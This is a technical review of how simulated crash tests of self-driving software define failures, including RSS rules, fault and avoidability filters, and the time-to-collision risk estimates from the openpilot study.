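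The order in which the two gaps become unsafe matters at a crosswalk. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road when a car at 11.1 m/s is 12 m away. The gap along the road is still safe until it shrinks to 9.0 m, when the car must brake at 0.7$g$. If the pedestrian runs out when the car is only 6 m away, the gap along the road is already unsafe, so the sideways gap becomes unsafe last. The car's proper response is then only to avoid swerving towards the pedestrian. It doesn't have to brake, although braking would make the impact less severe.

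Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions would occur if every road user responded properly. The safe distance is defined to give a car enough room to stop even in the worst case. The proof depends on the formula's assumptions, so a front car that brakes harder than the assumed limit $b_f$ can still cause a crash.

### Counting only improper driving

Corso and colleagues used RSS to label each time step of a run as proper or improper driving by the car. They wrote $f_{\text{imp}}$ for the improper share of the run and redefined failure as

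$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau \in E : f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

where $\tau$ is a run, $E$ is the old set of collisions, and $f_{\text{crit}}$ is a cutoff that the tester chooses, from zero up to but not including one. Every failure under the new rule is also a failure under the old one. A pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is no longer a failure, because the car has done nothing improper.

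They trained one search program with the old reward and one with the new, each in a simulation with a single pedestrian. They then sampled 1,000 sequences of disturbances and kept those that ended in a collision. With the old reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the new reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than 25% of the time steps in most of them. As in the aircraft and ship tests, these results do not measure how often the car would crash.

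One published example from each search shows the difference. In the example found with the old reward, a pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. The car had slowed down and kept straight, so its driving was proper. In the example found with the new reward, a pedestrian walked out in front of the car, which failed to stop because of errors in its sensor readings. The RSS check used the pedestrian's true position, so the driving counted as improper even though the formula that controlled the car may have worked as designed. An engineer reviewing this failure would probably start with the sensors.

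The share of a run that counts as improper is useful for separating some improper driving from none, but it is a poor measure of how bad the driving was. A car that never brakes may score only about 25%. Suppose it starts 35 m from the crosswalk, the distance in the 2020 summary, and drives at 11.1 m/s into a pedestrian standing in its lane. The run lasts 3.2 seconds, and only the last 9.0 m, or 0.8 seconds, counts as improper, which is 26% of the run. If the simulation had started 70 m away, the same crash would have scored 13%, so a cutoff of 20% would count the crash as a failure in the first run but not in the second. Gentle braking can even raise the share. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² over the last 9.0 m hits the pedestrian at 8.3 m/s instead of 11.1 m/s, but it takes longer to get there and scores 28%.

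The comparison also changed more than the definition of failure. The old reward guided the search with the distance between the car and the pedestrian, while the new one replaced that distance with $f_{\text{imp}}$. Some of the improvement could have come from dropping a term that rewarded pedestrians for standing next to a stopped car. (The printed formula subtracts the improper share from the reward, which would steer the search towards proper driving. The explanation beside it implies the opposite, so the minus sign may be a misprint.)

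Corso and colleagues used only the RSS rules about distances along the road and to the side. They left out the rules on priority, so they judged the car the same way whether the pedestrian was on the crosswalk or crossing elsewhere. In the full RSS model, pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street and cars must yield to them. Corso and colleagues also left out the duty to avoid an accident that someone else is causing. With that duty included, the car that a pedestrian walked into from the side might have been at fault, if braking harder would have prevented the contact.

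### How the parameters change the list of failures

Corso and colleagues warned that companies should choose the RSS parameters carefully, because these affect which types of failure the search finds. The table shows the safe distance for a car approaching a stationary object at 11.1 m/s, with two braking rates and two response times. The lower braking rate is an invented value that might suit a wet road.

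| Braking the car must achieve | No response time | Response time of 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 6.86 m/s² (0.7$g$) | 9.0 m | 22.2 m |
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 29.8 m |

Suppose a pedestrian runs out when the car is 12 m away, and the car never brakes and hits them. If we assume no response time and braking of 6.86 m/s², the car should have started braking at 9.0 m, so the collision is a failure. If we instead assume braking of 4 m/s², the safe distance is 15.4 m, and the car could not have stopped in the 12 m available. Its only duty was then to keep straight, so the same collision is not a failure.

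When the pedestrian has been standing in the road all along, the slower braking rate makes the rule stricter. The car must begin braking at 15.4 m instead of 9.0 m, so a car that never brakes drives improperly for 1.4 seconds instead of 0.8. Whether a setting is cautious or lenient therefore depends on the kind of encounter.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a similar choice for the driving software itself. A car that assumes the vehicle in front could brake extremely hard will rarely be wrong, but it has to leave gaps so large that normal traffic becomes impossible. They argued that regulators should set reasonable values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which reports on a project to check and improve RSS, adds that a real car needs correct measurements of its surroundings and some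 knowledge of the road and the other vehicle. A simulator provides all of this exactly, so a tester can apply RSS to a simulated crash much more reliably than a car can while driving, but the tester still has to choose the braking rates.

### Changing the search and leaving the rule alone

Corso and colleagues' second complaint about adaptive stress testing was that it kept finding the same failure. They addressed this in a separate experiment with two cars and two pedestrians. The lead car started 20 m from the crosswalk at 11.1 m/s, and the second car started 17 m behind it at 12.5 m/s. One pedestrian walked slowly into the road from each side.

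This experiment used distance thresholds instead of RSS. A run failed if the lead car came within 0.5 m of a pedestrian, or if the two cars came within 0.5 m of each other along the road. In the paper, the pedestrian condition is a distance of less than 0.5 m along the road *or* to the side. Taken literally, that would flag someone crossing far ahead of a stopped car, but the descriptions of the failures suggest that the pedestrian had to be close in both directions.

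The only change was to the reward for a failure. In the plain version, every failure earned zero, so the most likely one scored highest. In the new version, a failure earned more if it looked different from the failures the search had already found. To compare two paths, the program cut each into $n$ pieces, replaced each piece with its average position $c^i$, and averaged the distances between matching positions:

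$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert$$

The reward for a failure was the average of $D$ over the best failures found so far, multiplied by a constant that the tester chooses. Both searches ran Monte Carlo tree search for the same number of iterations and returned 25 failures each.

| Type of failure | Plain reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
|---|---|---|
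| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the plain reward, all 25 failures were versions of one event, in which the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then approached it. The new reward also exposed a lead car that braked too little and a second car that followed too closely.

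The specification was the same in both columns. The ten new failures would also have counted under the plain reward, but that search never found them, so the zeros in the first column are no evidence that the car was free of those faults. The 15 pedestrian-induced runs stayed on the list because they still counted as failures under the specification, and more searching would not remove them.

One way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to relabel recorded runs. Under RSS, the run in which a pedestrian walks up to a stopped car changes from unsafe to safe, so the specification has changed. This can lower the failure probability, because fewer runs count as failures. The reward for dissimilar paths changes only which runs are tried next, so every recorded run keeps its label and the failure probability stays the same.

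A search that rewards variety no longer returns the most likely failures. With a large enough constant, a strange and improbable path can score higher than an ordinary one. The formula also determines what counts as variety. Because $D$ compares only positions, two cars that follow the same line to the same spot, one at a steady 3 m/s and the other at a steady 10 m/s, get a dissimilarity of about zero, even though the collisions would be very different for an injured pedestrian. Corso and colleagues suggested combining the two changes in future work, so that a search would look for varied failures among those in which the car drove improperly.

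Most programs that generate hostile traffic still optimise for collisions of any kind or report them as the main result, according to Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. *Dynasto*, by Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), is an exception. They tested two driving programs on a simulated two-lane highway, changing first the definition of a failure and then the search. They trained a hostile car to seek only *valid* collisions, those in which it had left the tested car a safe distance before cutting in or braking. It found more valid collisions than an earlier program that sought collisions of every kind. They then kept that definition and widened the search by replaying the hostile car's recorded moves from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. With the same total budget, this found 60% to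 70% more valid collisions.

Humeniuk and colleagues assumed braking of 5 m/s², a response time of 0.2 seconds and a minimum gap of 5 m. Those values give a safe distance of about 19.5 m for a car approaching a stationary object at 11.1 m/s, more than twice the 9.0 m given by the crosswalk study's parameters.

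## Which collisions count: fault, avoidability and the competent driver

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) removes crashes that were not the car's fault from a list of failures, but it requires a set of driving rules and parameters. Testers also use simpler filters. One assigns fault from the positions and speeds of the two parties at the moment of contact. Another calculates whether the car could have avoided the crash, and a third compares the car with a competent human driver. These filters give different results for ordinary crashes, and each discards some that a designer would want to know about.

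### Fault from positions and speeds

nuPlan is a widely used benchmark for the part of driving software that chooses a car's path and speed. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, followed its approach to fault in a new benchmark called BehaviorBench. Their rule uses three facts about a collision:

- whether either party was stationary, meaning slower than 0.1 m/s
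- whether the other party was ahead of the tested car (inside a 60° cone), behind it (inside a 30° sector) or to the side
- whether the gap between them was closing faster than 0.5 m/s

| Situation at contact | Is the tested car at fault? |
|---|---|
| The tested car is stationary | no |
| The other party is stationary | yes |
| The other party is ahead and the gap is closing | yes |
| The other party is behind | only if the tested car is changing lanes |
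| Any other contact, such as a side impact | only if the tested car is changing lanes |

A car counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two of the map's lane lines and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 m relative to its heading. Requiring both avoids blaming a car that is just following a bend or a narrow road.

According to the table, a stopped car is not at fault if a pedestrian walks into it. But according to the accompanying text, a car is always at fault for contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The table has no row for vulnerable road users, and Distelzweig and colleagues do not explain which rule takes priority. The verdict on this collision therefore depends on whether a programmer checks first for a stopped car or for a pedestrian.

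The order matters because pedestrians and cyclists in BehaviorBench replay recorded movements and cannot react to the tested car. If the car stops where the recorded driver kept going, a recorded pedestrian may walk into it, whereas a real one would have walked round it. If contact with a pedestrian always counts as the car's fault, the benchmark penalises the car for a limitation of the simulation.

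Judging fault by position also gives wrong answers in traffic. If another driver cuts in and brakes, the tested car is judged at fault for hitting the car ahead, even if it had no time to respond. If the tested car drives straight out of a side road without giving way and another car hits its side, it is judged not at fault because it wasn't changing lanes. BehaviorBench doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so its rule can't take them into account.

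A car that brakes to a halt for no reason and is hit from behind is not at fault either. Distelzweig and colleagues found that their cautious driving policy collided slightly more often than their normal one, and suggested that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke collisions. A rule that excuses nearly every impact from behind will miss some of the collisions provoked this way.

The filter also has less effect on a car's overall score than it might seem. The score for one run is

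$$(1 - C)(1 - R)\,G \times B$$

where $C$ is 1 if the car caused a collision, $R$ is 1 if it left the road, $G$ is 1 if it reached its goal, and $B$ is a number from 0 to 1 for comfort and lane-keeping. Any collision ends the run. A blameless car that has not yet reached its goal therefore has $G = 0$ and scores zero, exactly as if it had caused the crash. The filter does affect the at-fault collision rate, which Distelzweig and colleagues report separately.

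The at-fault collision rate depends heavily on the surrounding traffic. One planner that had learned to drive among copies of itself caused almost no collisions when tested among those copies. Its at-fault rate was about ten times higher among cars that used a simple car-following formula.

### Proving that a safe response existed

A tester who wants to find faults in the software may care less about blame than about whether the car could have avoided the crash. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) looked for failures in which the car could provably have stayed safe. They pointed out that "do not crash" is trivial to violate, because a slow car can always cut in too close in front of a fast one.

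Their proof uses a *controlled invariant set*, a set of safe states that the car can always stay inside. In a simulation that advances in steps, let $F(x, u, d)$ be the state that follows $x$ when the car applies control input $u$ and the disturbance is $d$. A set $K$ of safe states is controlled invariant if every state $x$ in $K$ has at least one input $u$ that keeps $F(x, u, d)$ in $K$, whatever $d$ is. Since the next state is also in $K$, the car can stay in $K$ at every later step. If a car starts in $K$ and still breaks the safety rule, a better controller could have prevented it.

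Chou and colleagues tried this on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front. The state consisted of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. The gap had to be at least 4 m and at least the distance the rear car would travel in 1.7 seconds. The disturbance was the acceleration of the car in front.

They took starting states from the edge of the set, where the car has the fewest safe options. To choose the lead car's movements, they solved the reverse problem, which looks for movements that force a violation however the following car responds. Against these movements, seven of nine simple controllers broke the specification in every run that began on the edge. The two that planned furthest ahead broke it in only 15% of runs.

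Chou and colleagues also checked how many failures from an ordinary search lacked such a proof. They ran the falsification tool S-TaLiRo 100 times on each of seven controllers. For each of six simple controllers, it found a failure in 93 to 97 runs, and 4 to 6 of those failures began outside the set. For Comma AI's open-source driving software, it found a failure in 68 runs, and 17 of those, a quarter, began outside the set. These failures were gaps that became too short, not necessarily crashes.

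The computed set may be smaller than the largest one that exists, so a failure that starts outside the computed set may still have been avoidable.

The proof also depends on the assumed limits of both cars. Chou and colleagues allowed the following car only comfortable braking, about 2.9 m/s² for the mass they used, although they listed a physical limit of about 7.9 m/s². From 11.1 m/s, a car needs 20.9 m to stop with comfortable braking and 7.8 m at the physical limit. Their set can therefore exclude situations in which emergency braking would have prevented a collision. They also assumed that the car in front never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s², so the proof doesn't cover an emergency stop by that car.

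The driving software can remain a black box, but the tester needs a mathematical model of how the car and the disturbance behave that is simple enough for a computer to calculate the set. This is feasible for three variables in a single lane, but much harder for a junction full of vehicles and pedestrians.

### A simpler test of the last two seconds

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used a much cheaper calculation. They had language models write movements for two hostile cars on a multi-lane road in the CARLA simulator. After each collision, a program checked the tested car's situation at several moments during the last two seconds before impact. It labelled the collision avoidable if, at any of those moments, the car had either

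- at least 5 m of free space to one side, or
- a clear distance ahead greater than $d_{\text{stop}} = \dfrac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5$ m, with $a = 6.5$ m/s².

At 11.1 m/s, the speed of the car in the crosswalk tests,

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5 \approx 9.5 + 1.5 = 11.0 \text{ m}$$

Ghazal and colleagues tested CARLA's built-in driving program, the Traffic Manager, at two speeds. They also tested a version of TransFuser, which learned to drive from examples, in the faster set-up.

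| Driving software | Set-up | Share of collisions labelled avoidable | Avoidable collisions per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Manager | 60 mph | 39.8% | 36.7 |
| TransFuser | 60 mph | 84.1% | 61.8 |
| Traffic Manager | about 48 mph | 80.3% | 72.5 |

At 60 mph, TransFuser looks worse than the Traffic Manager if only avoidable collisions count, but the ranking reverses if every collision counts. The Traffic Manager crashed in about 91 of every 100 tests, and the published figures imply about 74 for TransFuser. The comparison is rough because the search generated new tests for each program and the results varied widely between repetitions. The language model also had instructions to prefer avoidable collisions, so the shares of avoidable collisions partly reflect how well it followed them.

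The two-second window may explain some of the difference between the Traffic Manager's results at the two speeds. Suppose a car drives at constant speed towards a stationary obstacle with no room to swerve. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), it is 53.6 m away when the window opens, but $d_{\text{stop}}$ is 56.8 m, so the rule counts the collision as unavoidable, even if the obstacle had been visible for a kilometre. At 48 mph, the car is 42.9 m away and needs only 36.9 m to stop, so the rule counts the collision as avoidable. However, the hostile cars in the tests were usually moving. Speed also cannot be the whole explanation, because the avoidable share was about 31% at both speeds with PAFOT, a rival search method.

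In other situations the rule classes collisions as avoidable too readily. It includes no reaction time, and it counts 5 m of free space even a fraction of a second before impact, when no car could move into it. One favourable moment is enough, so a collision may also count as avoidable when a car swerves into the lane half a second before impact, because the lane was clear a second earlier.

The rule gives its strangest results when other road users run into the car. A stopped car has a required stopping distance of 1.5 m, so if it has 20 m of clear road ahead, the rule counts a collision with someone who walks into its side as avoidable. It also counts being hit from behind on an open road as avoidable, although braking would have made the collision worse. Ghazal and colleagues tested only collisions between vehicles, and their program can exclude impacts from behind. They describe the rule's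 four numbers as heuristic and an "avoidable" label as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

### What a competent driver would have done

The third filter counts a collision if a competent human driver would have avoided it. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, describes such a driver. Waymo's NIEON model represents a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict.

A model of this kind must specify at least three things: when the driver could notice the danger, how long they take to respond, and how hard they brake. Suppose the reference driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 6.5 m/s². At 11.1 m/s, this driver travels 11.1 m before braking and another 9.5 m while braking, so they need 20.6 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the reference driver hits them, so the filter doesn't count it as a failure when a tested car does the same.

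That verdict can hide two faults. A computer that responds in 0.1 seconds could stop in 10.6 m, so it could have prevented a collision that a person could not. The tested car may also have driven much worse than the reference driver. After one second, the reference driver has 3.9 m left to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 8.5 m/s. A car that never brakes hits them at 11.1 m/s, but a filter that checks only whether a collision happened treats the two the same. Comparing impact speeds as well would show the difference.

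Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They argue that tests against a reference human focus on showing that the machine does better than people overall, and may overlook cases where the machine fails but a person would succeed. For example, suppose a human model crashes in 50 of 1,000 tests and the driving software crashes in 30. The software crashes less often, but 10 of its crashes could be in tests that the human model passes easily. A tester can find those 10 only by comparing the results test by test.

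### Five crashes under three filters

The table applies the filters to five invented crashes. The fault column follows BehaviorBench, the two-second column uses a literal reading of the rule in *Teach-to-Crash*, and the last column uses the invented driver with a one-second response. In every crash, the tested car has less than 5 m of free space on either side.

| Crash | Fault by position | Two-second rule | Reference driver |
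|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian walks into the side of a stopped car with 20 m of clear road ahead | not counted in the table, counted in the text | counted | not counted |
| A lorry hits the back of the car, which is driving at 11.1 m/s on an open road | not counted | counted | not counted |
| A van runs a red light in view of the car, which is 30 m away at 11.1 m/s and never brakes. The van hits its side | not counted | counted | counted |
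| The car drives at 60 mph into a broken-down lorry that was visible from far away | counted | not counted | counted |
| A pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of the car, which is driving at 11.1 m/s and never brakes | counted | counted | not counted |

The filters give conflicting results for each of the five collisions. The van collision was legally the other driver's fault but still preventable. The tested car had 30 m to stop and needed 20.6 m even with a human response time, yet the position-based rule removes the crash from the list. An engineer who reads only the at-fault collisions would not learn that the car doesn't brake for drivers who run red lights.

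### Impossible tests and effortless passes

Li, Sifakis and the same co-authors later reviewed the field in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. To show how often tests unjustly reject cars, they collected counts from studies in which researchers had re-examined simulated crashes and determined who was responsible.

| Source of the tests | Crashes examined | Crashes not attributable to the tested car |
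|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| Traffic with random starting positions and constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |

Different people made these judgements using different criteria, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, they show that a raw crash count can mostly reflect how other vehicles behave. We can't tell from these percentages how many of the 151 AV-Fuzzer crashes a good driver could have prevented, because a good driver might have avoided some of the crashes attributed to another vehicle.

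Instead of filtering crashes afterwards, Li and colleagues build tests in which a safe response always exists. The tested car has to give way to a car approaching on another road, and a third vehicle is standing still beyond the point where their routes meet. The other drivers obey the traffic rules, and the tested car starts far enough back to stop before that point. It can therefore always wait. Going first is also safe if

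$$T \leq \frac{x_a}{v_{\text{lim}}} \quad \text{and} \quad B \leq x_f$$

where $T$ is the time the tested car needs to reach the meeting point, $x_a$ is the approaching car's distance from that point, and $v_{\text{lim}}$ is its speed, which the test sets to the speed limit. $B$ is the distance the tested car then needs to stop, and $x_f$ is the distance to the stationary vehicle.

Suppose the tested car is 11 m from the meeting point at 5 m/s, can accelerate at 3 m/s² and can brake at 6 m/s². It reaches the point after 1.5 seconds at about 9.5 m/s and needs another 7.6 m to stop. If the speed limit is 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the tested car can safely go first when the approaching car is at least 21 m away and the stationary vehicle is at least 7.6 m beyond the point. The hardest test it can pass by going first uses exactly those distances.

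The 2025 review reports tests of eight open driving programs at merges, during lane changes, and at junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. The most common failure was going first when the car should have waited. Seven programs did this in at least two of the four settings, and the eighth, LMDrive, did it in one. At junctions with yield signs, those seven failed in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. The researchers concentrated the tests around the hardest distances, so the programs would fail much less often in ordinary traffic. Even at those distances, a safe option existed every time.

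Five of the eight programs also failed some tests that were easier than ones they had passed. Apollo did so in 3.9% of lane-change tests, and MILE in 7.3% of tests at traffic lights. Testers would have missed these failures if they had assumed, as they often do, that a car that passes the hardest case will pass the easier ones.

Even stopping distance was inconsistent. Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop when a test began at 27.5 m/s than when it braked from 30 m/s, measured from the point where it had slowed to 27.5 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 m. A tester who judges avoidability by the program's own, longer stopping distance will label some crashes unavoidable because of the defect that caused them. Using the physical limit of the brakes avoids this problem.

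The review also criticizes many tests as too easy to pass. Suppose a car merges onto a main road without looking, at the same constant speed as a car already on that road. They collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at the same time, which happens only if their starting distances from it differ by no more than 10 m. If a tester picks each distance at random between 0 and 100 m, the careless car passes 81% of the tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* therefore recommends tests that a car will fail unless it changes its speed.

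A car can also avoid collisions by not moving. Apollo waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of the merge tests, and Autoware, MILE and TransFuser did not move in the lane-change tests. No filter on collisions can find these problems, because there is no collision to classify, so the tester has to add a rule about progress.

Requiring other drivers in the tests to obey the law excludes the same preventable crashes that a filter based on fault would discard. Under the review's approach, a crash shouldn't count against the tested car if another vehicle caused it by running a stop sign. But real drivers do run stop signs, sometimes slowly and in full view, and tests without such drivers can't show whether the car would brake.

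### The dispute over blame

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, object to ruling out situations in which the car is not at fault. They give three reasons: the rules can contradict one another, the specification grows rapidly as it covers more combinations of circumstances, and fault is partly a matter of opinion.

BehaviorBench has the first problem, since its table and its text contradict each other on the stopped car. The second would arise if a tester added four yes-or-no facts to the table's five situations. If those facts were whether the other party was a pedestrian, who had priority, whether a light was red, and whether something blocked the view, the tester would have 80 combinations to decide. As for opinion, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* mentions a tool that uses a language model to assign responsibility for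 simulated crashes, and its verdicts sometimes differ from those of people.

Norden and colleagues prefer to weight dangerous events by how likely they are. When they tested Comma AI's openpilot, they simulated other drivers with a model based on real traffic and estimated how often dangerous events would occur, whoever was to blame. A reckless cut-in still counts, but only as often as it occurs in the model. Most of the absurd crashes that an adversarial search produces therefore add little to the estimate, because they are very improbable. Common events such as careless lane changes carry more weight, even when the other driver is legally responsible. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is only as good as the traffic model.

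They do let a tester include blame in one place, the *objective function* (also called the cost function), which guides the search. For example, the score could be the smallest time-to-collision in a run, plus a bonus if the car drove properly, with any score below 0.5 seconds counting as a failure. With a bonus of 2 seconds, a run in which the car drove properly can never fail, so the bonus works like a filter. With a bonus of 0.2 seconds, a blameless crash scores 0.2 and still counts as a failure, but a blameless near miss at 0.4 seconds scores 0.6 and doesn't. Someone still has to choose the size of the bonus and define proper driving, so the subjective judgement remains. Unlike a filter, though, a small bonus can move blameless crashes down the list without deleting them.

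The two sides also test for different purposes. Li, Sifakis and their co-authors want each failure to reveal a defect in the software, and an unavoidable collision reveals none. Norden and colleagues want to estimate the risk on the road, where a crash can hurt a passenger whoever caused it. Filtering out some collisions helps with finding defects but distorts the estimate of risk. For finding defects, avoidability seems a better basis for the filter than fault, because it keeps the collision with the van that ran the red light and drops the one with the car that cut in and left no room to stop. Testers can also label every collision separately for fault and avoidability, so that anyone who disagrees with the definition can recount the failures without rerunning the tests.

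### Failures in only one simulator

Some testers also discard failures that do not appear in every simulator, as Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco did in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. On average, only 47% of the failures they found with a single simulator passed this check. Searching with two simulators at once raised the share to 70%. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, reached 65%.

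They give the example of a lane-keeping program tested on a 70 m road with three bends. The car left its lane in the simulators Donkey and BeamNG but stayed in it in Udacity. Under a rule that requires all three to agree, this failure is invalid. The simulators could disagree because Donkey and BeamNG share a quirk, or because Udacity makes tight bends too easy. A majority vote would keep the failure, but a trial with a real car on a similar road would give better evidence than either rule.

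## A highway test of openpilot: a risk metric and its threshold

A tester who doesn't want to sort crashes by blame or avoidability can score every run and count those below a threshold. Norden and colleagues, who objected to assigning blame, did this in 2019 with openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance program for highways. By then openpilot was in more than 4,500 vehicles and had driven over 10 million miles, but Comma AI had released no rigorous safety statistics. The results are dated because they describe the 2019 software, but the method is still useful.

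### One number for each run

Norden and colleagues write $f$ for the cost function, where low scores mean danger, and $\gamma$ for its threshold. They estimate the failure probability

$$p_\gamma = P_0(f(X) < \gamma)$$

where $X$ stands for the disturbances in a run and $P_0$ is a model of ordinary traffic.

Each run put six vehicles on a 1 km stretch of highway in the CARLA simulator, with openpilot driving one of them. The run lasted 10 seconds, or less if there was a collision. $X$ consisted of 426 numbers. Eighteen set the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and four set the weather. The remaining 404 were weights in a neural network that controlled the other five vehicles by imitating human drivers.

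Norden and colleagues suggest that $f$ could be the smallest distance to any other object, the largest acceleration, or the largest jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). To test the vision system, $f$ could measure how badly it confuses one kind of object with another. Accelerations, jerks and perception errors get a minus sign, so that low scores still mean danger.

The choice of metric affects which runs look dangerous. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 5 m short of a queue, the run scores badly on acceleration but well on distance. The scores are reversed if the car rolls gently into the vehicle ahead.

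### Time-to-collision

For the openpilot test, Norden and colleagues chose *time-to-collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed or direction. Hayward introduced it in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it the most used measure of how critical a traffic situation is. For a car that is catching up with the one in front,

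$$\text{TTC} = \frac{g}{v - v_f}$$

where $g$ is the gap between them, $v$ is the rear car's speed and $v_f$ is the front car's speed. A car at 25 m/s that is 10 m behind a car at 20 m/s has a time-to-collision of $10/5 = 2$ seconds. If it keeps going until the gap is 0.5 m, the time-to-collision is 0.1 seconds. If the rear car isn't catching up, the time-to-collision is infinite, however small the gap.

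Norden and colleagues used a version that also handles sideways movement. It draws a box around each vehicle and calculates when two boxes would overlap. The score for a run is

$$f(X) = \min_t \min_i T_i(t)$$

where $T_i(t)$ is the time-to-collision with vehicle $i$ at moment $t$. The worst moment with any one of the five other vehicles therefore sets the score, and a collision with any of them scores zero.

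### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Estimating a probability $p$ by random sampling with a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $(1-p)/(p\varepsilon^2)$ runs, which is about a million for a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an error of 10%. Norden and colleagues drew about 160,000 runs to get a reference value. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, only about 16 of those runs would be failures, so the reference value itself has a relative error of about 25%.

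Their faster method, *adaptive multilevel splitting*, approaches the threshold through a series of easier ones. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of runs from $P_0$ and score them.
2. Set a new level that separates the safest runs from the rest, and record the share of runs below it.
3. Discard the safest runs and replace them with copies of the others. Change each copy slightly, in a way that respects the traffic model and keeps its score below the level.
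4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches $\gamma$, then multiply the recorded shares.

Suppose a tester starts with ten runs, which score 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.6 seconds, and discards the safest five in each round. The first level is 4 seconds, and half the runs are below it. The later rounds might go like this:

| Round | Level | Runs below the level | Product of the shares |
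|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 s | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 s | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.9 s | 5 of 10 | 0.125 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 13 | 0.2 s | 5 of 10 | 0.000122 |
| 14 | 0.1 s | 8 of 10 | 0.000098 |

The estimate is about 1 in 10,000. If each copy needs one new simulation, the tester has used 75 runs, whereas random sampling would need 10,000 on average to see one failure.

An estimate from ten starting runs would be very unreliable, so Norden and colleagues started with 450 and repeated the procedure seven times. At a threshold of 0.1 seconds, their estimates had up to ten times less variance than estimates from random sampling with the same number of simulations. The method can still miss whole types of failure, because it produces every later run by making small, successive changes to one of the first 450. If those changes never lead to a particular type of crash, the estimate does not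 include it.

### One failure in 1,250 miles

With $\gamma = 0.1$ seconds, openpilot failed in about 1 of every 10,000 runs. A car at 20 m/s covers 200 m in a 10-second run, so 10,000 runs cover 2,000 km, or about 1,250 miles per failure.

This conversion treats a long drive as a series of 10-second runs, each starting afresh. Norden and colleagues drew each vehicle's starting position independently, although real drivers choose their positions in response to the cars around them. Under the published formulas, it rains in about 42% of runs, far more often than on most highways, and rain contributed to many of the failures. Openpilot would probably have failed less often on a drier simulated road.

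The simulated car also lacked two of openpilot's safeguards. CARLA had no radar model, although most cars with openpilot used radar to help detect vehicles. The test left out the system that disengages openpilot when the driver stops watching the road.

Norden and colleagues could compare their result only with published *disengagement* rates, which measure how often a human driver takes over. Comma AI claimed one disengagement per hour in 2018, or about one every 45 miles at the speeds in this test. This is consistent with one failure in 1,250 miles, because drivers usually take over long before a collision is a tenth of a second away.

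### Moving the threshold

| Threshold $\gamma$ | Share of runs that fail | Average distance between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1,250 miles |
| 0.8 s | about 1 in 1,000 | about 125 miles |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds increases the failure rate tenfold without any change to openpilot. The rate changes most sharply near a threshold of 1 second, so two testers who chose 0.9 and 1.1 seconds could report very different failure rates for the same software.

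Common thresholds lie on both sides of that change. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark for AI reasoning about driving, labels a run unsafe below 0.5 seconds and a near miss below 1 second. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of traffic-safety measures, gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold. It also cites a comparison in which the single-lane formula and a two-dimensional version differed by roughly 20%, even for values below 1.5 seconds. A difference of that size could turn a score of 1.1 seconds into 0.9, so near 1 second the choice of formula could matter as much as the threshold.

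The threshold also determines what kind of event counts as a failure. Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at speed $u$ with a time-to-collision of $T$. The gap is $uT$, so the car must brake at

$$\frac{u^2}{2uT} = \frac{u}{2T}$$

to avoid contact, assuming the car ahead keeps its speed. At $T = 0.1$ seconds and a closing speed of 5 m/s, that is 25 m/s², far more than ordinary brakes can achieve. With braking of 7 m/s², a car can avoid contact only if it is closing at less than 1.4 m/s. Most failures at 0.1 seconds are therefore likely to be actual collisions, although Norden and colleagues chose this threshold to include some extremely dangerous near misses too.

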